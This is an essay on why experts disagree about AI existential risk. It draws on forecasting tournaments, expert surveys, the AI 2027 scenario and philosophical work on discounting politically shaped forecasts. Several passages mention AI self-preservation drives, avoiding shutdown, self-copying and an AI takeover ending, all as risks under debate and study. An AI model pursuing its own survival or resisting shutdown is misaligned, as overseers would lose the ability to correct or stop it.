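Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at about 50%, LeCun puts it at zero, and the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy put it at almost 100%. Hinton and LeCun both know very well how AI works, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

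Nobody appears to have compared AI experts' risk estimates with their party or left-right position. Plutzer and colleagues made this comparison for scientists' views on older technologies, and found that politics influenced their judgments too. Studies of AI experts have recorded their profession, employer, community, reading and general views about how fast the world changes. Any of these could be correlated with politics, but none measures it.

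### Profession, employer and community

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Participants in such tournaments give probabilities for defined events and are scored on the outcomes. This one had 169 participants, made up of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests on geopolitics. They explained their forecasts to one another and could earn money for persuading others.

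The institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. Experts on AI put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Joining it may raise people's estimates of the risk, but people who already fear extinction also have reason to join a movement that wants to prevent it. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and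 nuclear weapons. Belonging to a community that worries about all three dangers would produce that pattern, as would a general sense that civilization is fragile, but a dislike of AI companies would not.

Concern about extinction extends beyond effective altruists. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most people they contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

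The wording mattered even more for arrival forecasts. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. In an earlier survey by Grace's group, from 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. Nobody has established why the two groups differed.

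Experts' views on AI risk seem to depend less on who employs them than on whether they work on safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for machine learning conferences, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If commercial interest were the main reason for scepticism, we would expect a wider gap between industry staff and academics. But the comparison is weak, because the published percentages imply that only about 14 industry staff and eight safety researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that also funded the survey.

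### Familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests that many AI researchers are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

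The experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think it would have no goals of its own and that people exaggerate the risks. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The split was only partial, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

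Familiarity was only weakly related to concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

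Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Participants' opinions hardly changed after reading any of them. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but a much longer test gave a similar result.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

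*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the questions that would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by effective altruists and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

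In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a permanent collapse, such as a population below one million for a million years. The table gives the median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
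| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because the sceptics had persuaded them. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics still rejected the case for concern after 80 hours of work, so unfamiliarity with it cannot fully explain scepticism.

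The groups also disagreed little about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics expected AI to take longer to surpass humans in every area, thought it less likely to develop goals that would lead to extinction, thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and had more confidence that society would respond in time.

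The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant by only about one percentage point, from nearly 23. If the testers didn't find these abilities, the concerned participant would become a little less worried. If they did, the sceptic would become more worried, but would still put the risk of catastrophe at around 1%.

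Some of the remaining gap came from different ideas about what happens by default. Many sceptics thought extinction required a long chain of unlikely events. If it takes five steps, each with a 25% chance, the overall chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants tended to think survival required a long chain of successes. If humanity has to get five things right, each with a 95% chance, the chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Both calculations are correct, and neither relies on a political assumption. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' actual estimates.

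The groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics relied on the usual pace of change and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought past rates were a poor guide to something as new as an intelligence greater than ours, and noted that humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Each side said it would learn more if its own experts changed their minds than if the other side's did. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why people differ on these broader questions, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

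One sceptic complained that the concerned participants spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The study could not test this because it recruited those participants largely through one community, and so cannot separate the community's effect on their views from that of the arguments its members find convincing.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect some confirmation bias in the 2022 tournament, which they analyse in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues argue that people look harder for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong. That is plausible, but unbiased people could also keep disagreeing. If two groups expect much the same from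 the next few years, their discussions give them little new evidence about the rest of the century, so each has to rely on its priors, as the economists in Kay and colleagues' model do when their data are noisy.

### How the speed of progress changes the estimates

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and company staff, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of forecasts predicted far slower progress than AI company leaders, who had warned that superintelligence was close. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

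In the survey of May and June 2026, the experts forecast the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median chance by 2100 of 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Similarly, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of the chance of extinction when told to assume human-level AI by 2070.

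Two experts who agree on how dangerous a given system would be can still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, because one expects the system sooner. But timing explains only part of the dispute. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates more than a hundred times apart, though they were almost equally confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100.

The experts associated fast AI progress with benefits as well as harms. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they associated it with a ten-year increase in life expectancy. If their forecasts expressed only liking or disliking of AI, we would expect them to predict mostly benefits or mostly harms.

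Some of the panel's figures are forecasts of what the panel will later say, not of the events themselves. The institute's account of one question in *Introducing LEAP* treated such forecasts as probabilities of the events, and the institute corrected it after critics pointed out the error. The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, is also for the date when more than half the panellists will agree that AGI exists.

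### The charge that concern is ideological

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that fear of extinction and enthusiasm for superintelligence have the same ideological source. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which promotes using technology to take people beyond their biological limits) and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements' wealthy supporters pursue AGI as a route to utopia, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI companies harm now, such as badly paid data workers.

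Parts of this are well supported. Many leading advocates of AI safety belong to these movements, as do some founders and funders of AI companies. Longtermists also have an extra reason to care about extinction, because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. That is a reason to think extinction is worse, but not that it is more likely. Someone who cared only about people alive today would still have reason to act on a 3% chance of extinction this century. Longtermism probably influences who chooses to study the danger, and so helps explain why the experts on it are unusually worried.

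Membership in these movements also cannot explain everyone's worry. Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn about them, and the researchers in Grace's survey came from conference lists, not effective altruist groups. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about AI's present harms.

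The sociologist James Hughes objected in 2023 that the TESCREAL theory resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored left-wing transhumanists like him. Hughes (2020), in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, had withdrawn his prediction that attitudes to technology would become a new political dimension, separate from economics and culture. He argued that the public's attitudes had instead joined the existing culture war, but that a separate dimension still described intellectuals' debates on subjects such as nuclear power and engineered crops. The same may be true of debates about AI. Surveys find that most effective altruists place themselves on the left or centre-left, as do many of their fiercest critics, so a left-right scale might miss much of the disagreement even if researchers began to use one.

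### The charge that dismissal is self-interested

Critics make a similar accusation against people who dismiss the risk. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. It listed "existential risk" among the ideas behind a campaign against technology. Andreessen profits if governments don't regulate AI, and the manifesto declares a faith in technology and markets. LeCun worked for Meta when he made some of his best-known dismissals of the danger.

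But financial interests do not all favor one side of the debate. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried forecasters, was prepared to lose his shares in OpenAI in 2024 rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

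The superforecasters are the best evidence against the claim that self-interest explains low estimates of AI risk. They gave some of the lowest estimates, and most had no obvious stake in AI companies. But like Tetlock's foxes, they had built their reputations partly by resisting dramatic predictions, which could also have biased them. Whether we should discount a belief because of such influences is a separate question.

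### Two forecasts and a joint statement

Much of the dispute concerns facts, as two works published in April 2025 show. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. They thought people could keep control of advanced AI with methods like those already used in other dangerous industries.

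*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a fictional month-by-month scenario. An American company automates programming in early 2027, uses this to speed up its AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one ending, a race with China continues and AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

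In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that its arrival in the near future would not be normal. They said that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, independent audits and more expertise in government, and agreed that a secret burst of AI-driven research inside one company would be bad.

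Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether strong AGI would arrive soon. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought it might well come within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unlikely. They also disagreed about AI's impact, particularly about whether people could control an AI much more capable than themselves. Events could prove either side wrong on these points.

Values matter more when the two sides choose what to do without knowing who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict powerful models to a few companies or governments, because they think such policies concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They prefer to make institutions better able to withstand attacks and accidents. *AI 2027* is more favorable to slowing the most advanced work. Part of this disagreement is about whether restrictions would succeed,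 which is another forecast. The rest depends on how much freedom and economic benefit a person would give up to reduce a small or uncertain chance of disaster.

### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 tournament allows a fairly strict test, because its participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then. The table covers four of the AI questions. The first three are about standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The percentages are the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcome.

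| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and AI experts were mostly different people, but both expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

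Forecasters' accuracy on these questions about the next three years had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100.

Events in 2026 overtook several of the expert panel's newer forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean only about a 6% chance in the first year.

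METR measures the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

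The panellists did respond to such news. Asked to rank AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts gave an average of 7.86 in summer 2025 and 8.06 in spring 2026. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended close to the experts'. People defending an identity would be unlikely to move towards the other side like this. Even so, the median expert did not expect AGI until 2050, and the median superforecaster not until 2047.

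*AI 2027* overestimated the speed of AI progress, but by much less than the panel underestimated it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimated that real progress had run at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It judged the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate. It also reported that the scenario had wrongly expected China to combine its AI projects under the state by the middle of the year, and had been too optimistic about the security of American companies. The authors may have been generous in grading their own work, though they did publish these errors.

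Their next large milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. They estimate its date from how many times faster AI makes programmers work today, a number they call the uplift. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1:

months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

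With an uplift of 2, the milestone is about 21 months away, in spring 2028. An earlier METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low. With an uplift of 1.2, the milestone is about 33 months away. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, which gives about 13 months. Measuring programmers' current uplift more accurately could therefore considerably narrow disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive.

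People who accept the same measurements of AI still disagree about their implications. Some expect AI that can automate AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. This disagreement led METR (2025) to work with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The story in *AI 2027* depends on this kind of change, and the increase makes it harder to defend the view that advanced AI will arrive slowly.

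Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that organizations adopt technology slowly, has held up better, since an AI that can prove theorems does not by itself change how a hospital is organized. But the same update reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. This shows that customers are buying AI very quickly, though not how much their work has changed.

The year also produced some evidence on whether society will respond to danger, one of the four points of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two later Anthropic models. Sceptics who expected people to react to warning signs can cite both. A concerned expert could reply that the companies kept building more capable models.

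Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat teams of superforecasters, their view that human abilities are already close to the limit in such tasks would be wrong, regardless of anyone's politics.

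## How much to discount a forecast that politics predicts

Amory Lovins's forecast of American energy use turned out to be one of the best of the 1970s, but a reader at the time might have rejected it because he openly opposed nuclear power on political grounds.

That reader would have committed the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by its origin. Energy use in 2000 depended on prices, technology and economic growth, not on Lovins's motives. But a claim's origin matters when we rely on someone's word. We treat a forecast as evidence because we assume facts influenced the forecaster, and a strong enough political commitment could remove that influence.

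### When a cause undermines a belief

A belief can have a cause and still be justified. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief, since parents usually give that name to boys. A belief is suspect when its cause would have produced it whether or not it were true. For example, a friend who believes the baby is a boy only because he always wanted Tom to have a son would believe it just as firmly if Tom had a daughter.

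Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is safe, then hears a commentator's verdict on it. The table compares three invented commentators. The first ignores politics, the second leans towards saying "safe", and the third decides almost entirely on political grounds.

| Commentator | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Reader's chance that it is safe after hearing "safe" | Reader's chance that it is safe after hearing "dangerous" |
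|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores politics | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Leans towards "safe" | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Decides by politics | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The third commentator's verdict is no evidence either way, so the reader stays at 50%. Going lower, and concluding that the system is probably dangerous, would make sense only if the commentator said "safe" more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones. The second commentator's verdict is weak evidence when it is "safe" and good evidence when it is "dangerous", because someone who leans toward "safe" rarely says "dangerous" without a reason.

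It is hard to know which kind of commentator one is listening to. A link between politics and forecasts is not enough to put a forecaster in the bottom row. The economists Kay and colleagues studied had a small partisan gap in their forecasts, but those forecasts still followed growth, which varies by several percentage points between good and bad years.

### Doubting one's own forecast

People can also discover a suspicious cause behind their own beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction if they had studied at Oxford and to reject it if they had studied at Harvard, though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true by their meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") and sentences that are true because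 of how the world is.

White thinks a discovery like Cohen's is troubling only because it reveals that other capable people disagree. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that a dictator could brainwash a whole country, and the lack of dissenters would not make its beliefs any more reliable. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it.

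Her main example is an imaginary experiment. Volunteers read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill patients, and many are convinced that they do. The researchers then reveal that they used hidden images to make half of the volunteers misread the data, but do not say which half. A convinced volunteer cannot reply that the data were too compelling to misread, because misread data would have seemed compelling too. Each volunteer has a 50% chance of having been misled, so each should become less confident. The researchers could be victims of a similar trick, but they have no evidence of one and can ignore the possibility.

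Vavova's test therefore requires evidence of error, rather than requiring people to prove their own reliability from scratch, which White objects would undermine almost every belief. The Scandinavian molecular biologists are a realistic case. Nearly all of those with industry funding favoured engineered crops, while the others were evenly split. An industry-funded biologist who learned this would have some reason for doubt, unless there were independent reason to think that industry work teaches something about the crops that university work does not.

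AI experts have weaker evidence of this kind about themselves, since nobody has compared their risk estimates with their party politics. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", where learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason to investigate further.

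### Agreeing with one's side about everything

People's politics also tends to predict their views on largely separate questions. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi lists nine disputed claims on subjects including abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage and gun control. A view on one does not commit anyone to a view on most of the others. Yet in a survey of 406 Americans that he cites, political position correlated with each answer at between 0.48 and 0.58, and a single factor, roughly left against right, accounted for 44% of the variation.

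If one side were right about all nine questions, the other would be wrong about all nine, which is worse than guessing. Joshi compares this with a hard physics quiz, on which physicists would mostly give the same correct answers, while everyone else would guess and make scattered mistakes. It is hard to think of a psychological cause that would steer half a country to the wrong answer on one unrelated question after another. He thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything and that both absorb many of their views from the people and news around them. Confident partisans should therefore become less confident.

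Joshi makes an exception for people whose views follow from one principle. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will unsurprisingly get every landing calculation wrong. Libertarians and Marxists may similarly be wrong about many things because of one mistake.

The exception matters for AI because the questions that divide the two camps are related. Someone who believes that new technology always changes the world slowly will expect AI to arrive late and have mild effects, and will see little need for a pause. If that belief is wrong, all three conclusions could be wrong. Agreement within an AI camp is therefore less suspicious than agreement about both abortion and carbon taxes. The argument applies more strongly to someone whose forecasts about reactors, engineered crops and AI all match their party's line on taxes and guns.

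Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that clustering is not suspicious in itself. He imagines many people who think for themselves and have a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. Only about 0.6% of them will get all ten right (0.6¹⁰), but no other set of ten answers will be as common, so a cluster forms around the truth. Other clusters form around opinion leaders whom people copy. If there are two clusters, a person at the centre of one has roughly a 50% chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6% for a person picked at random. People in the mistaken cluster are there because they copied a leader who made some mistakes, not because they are especially drawn to falsehood.

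In the same model, however, a person's confidence in each answer the clusters disagree on should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless they have evidence about which cluster is right. Hedden suggests that people might find this evidence by remembering whether they reached their views independently. Such memories seem unreliable. Joshi cites experiments from 2003 in which participants judged a social policy almost entirely by their party's position on it but denied that the party had influenced them.

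### What a political outlook may get right

Values can lead people to real evidence. The critics of engineered crops who foresaw resistant weeds may have looked for that danger because they distrusted seed companies. Such evidence deserves its full weight, but the same critics had less reason to look for evidence on the other side.

Small biases in attention can also add up. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists five layers at which bias can enter, including which hypotheses to consider and which experts to believe, and argues that it usually pushes in the same direction at each one. If each layer multiplied the odds of a conclusion by 1.5, all five would multiply the odds by about 7.6. Someone who should have given the conclusion a 50% probability would instead give it 88%.

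The suspicion applies to both sides. A reader who discounts worried experts because of their community, but accepts sceptics at face value, will adopt the sceptics' estimate. Discounting both leaves the reader with the arguments and a prior, and there is no reason for that prior to be zero. But fairness is harder in politics than in private thought. Joshi, in *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation*, notes that it is unclear what people should do once they have moderated their beliefs and their opponents refuse to do the same.

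An outlook may also rest on evidence. A factory inspector who has seen many companies hide accidents may come to vote for the left and expect AI companies to cut corners. The inspector's politics would then predict the forecast without causing it. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) recalls how his beliefs changed after he moved to a liberal city while many of his friends stayed in conservative towns, and argues that such divergence can be rational. Joshi accepts that people who have seen different evidence can reasonably reach opposite conclusions. He recommends looking for the evidence the other side has seen, which would be a better remedy than averaging the two opinions.

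### Why a hundred forecasters may count as three

Agreement among forecasters is less valuable when they share an outlook, even if that outlook rests on evidence. Averaging cancels much of the error when forecasters make unrelated mistakes, because some guess too high and others too low, but forecasters who rely on the same sources tend to err in the same direction.

The loss can be calculated. Let v be the variance of each forecaster's error, meaning its average squared size, and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of:

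v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent forecasters has an error variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

A group's worth can never exceed 1 ÷ r, however large the group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows this for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. When r is 0.3, the 900 forecasters added between the second and third rows contribute almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

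The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally reliable, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the group takes a simple average. It also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone in a camp always put the danger ten points too high, averaging their forecasts would not remove the error, and the formula would overstate the value of the camp's forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) treats shared bias and dependence as separate limits on a crowd's accuracy.

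The correlation r is between forecasters' errors, not their answers. Astronomers who all predict the same eclipse agree because they are all right. Measuring r therefore requires outcomes, which exist for some kinds of forecast. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* finds that the equal-correlation model fits professional economists' forecasts almost perfectly, and that adding forecasters beyond the first five to ten brings little further benefit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between AI models' errors at 0.77. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.3.

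*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses shared errors among 6,608 people in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that first identified superforecasters. Teammates, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. People with the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Teams may not have been assigned at random, but the result suggests that a shared source of information contributes more to shared errors than a shared method does.

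In the AI dispute, nobody can measure r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for forecasts of extinction, and each side in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came largely from one pool of people. Suppose that 100 people in one camp read the same authors and their errors correlate at 0.3, while 20 people in the other camp come from many fields and their errors correlate at 0.05. The 100 then count as 3.3 independent forecasters and the 20 as about 10. Nobody knows which of the real camps, if either, resembles the group of 20.

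A survey average also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If 90 people gave the concerned group's final median of 20% and ten gave the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, the average would be 18%. If ten people gave 20% and 90 gave 0.12%, the average would be about 2%, even though the evidence about AI would be the same.

### Reading a politically convenient AI forecast

A senator who has always opposed regulating technology companies might say that AI will not be able to do most office jobs before 2040, that few people will lose work, and that Congress should therefore leave the companies alone. A reader should first separate the arrival forecast, the impact forecast and the policy. The policy does not follow from the forecasts, because someone could accept both and still want rules against fraud or cyberattacks. Politics is also more likely to have shaped some of these claims than others.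 In YouGov's poll on driverless cars, for example, the parties differed little on when the cars would arrive and more on regulation.

The next step is to ask what the senator would have said with the opposite politics and the same evidence. Statements by colleagues in the other party are a rough guide, as are the senator's own remarks from when the other party held the White House. If the forecast would probably have been reversed, it belongs in the bottom row of the commentator table, and the reader should keep their earlier estimate. This question is hardest to ask about forecasts that suit the reader's own side, which the reader is also most likely to have accepted too easily.

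A forecast deserves more weight when it works against its author's interests or commitments. Alvin Weinberg's institute, for example, forecast slow growth in energy use, which weakened the case for the reactors he supported. AI executives who warn about extinction seem to be speaking against their own interests, but such warnings could also win them favourable regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares is harder to explain by self-interest, though it is evidence that he was sincere and not that the dates he forecast are right.

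Finally, the senator's motives matter less the more of the argument the reader can check. METR's public test results have improved faster than most experts expected, which counts against an arrival date as late as 2040. On jobs, the senator could reply that organizations adopt new tools slowly and that software is only one kind of office work. Both points are reasonable whether or not the senator wants strict regulation.

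## Attempts to reduce political division over forecasts

Most people do not read carefully enough to correct for a senator's politics, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce political division itself. Some methods are meant to bring people's beliefs closer together, so that Republicans and Democrats would give more similar estimates of how dangerous AI is. Others are meant to make the two sides dislike each other less. A method that does one may not do the other, and researchers have tested many more methods for reducing dislike than for bringing beliefs together.

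Hardly any of the tests were about AI, and nobody appears to have tested whether any method narrows the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' forecasts of AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides' estimates were still more than a hundred times apart after eight weeks of discussion. Castelo and Ward's appeals to conservative values did not make conservatives more favourable to AI. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, statements about AI and jobs stopped affecting people's policy preferences within a couple of months.

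### Forecasting tournaments

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether taking part in a forecasting tournament would make people's politics more moderate, and published the results in 2019. Harford (2018) describes the design in *Why good forecasters become better people*. The researchers recruited people for a tournament lasting many months and randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group that did not. One question was whether Donald Trump would announce in his first 100 days as president that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

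By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on various policies and were less inclined to see the other side as extreme. Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing forecasters with everyone else, since people who enjoy forecasting may already be unusually moderate.

The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) explains why forecasting might reduce political division. People often talk about politics in all-or-nothing terms, such as that Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. Someone who has to give the trade war a probability must admit that it might not happen and think about how it could be avoided. Wishful thinking then lowers their score. Forecasters discover how little they know, and this humility is supposed to spread to their political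 opinions. In *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017), Mellers says that forecasters learn to "put aside their wishful thoughts and preferences".

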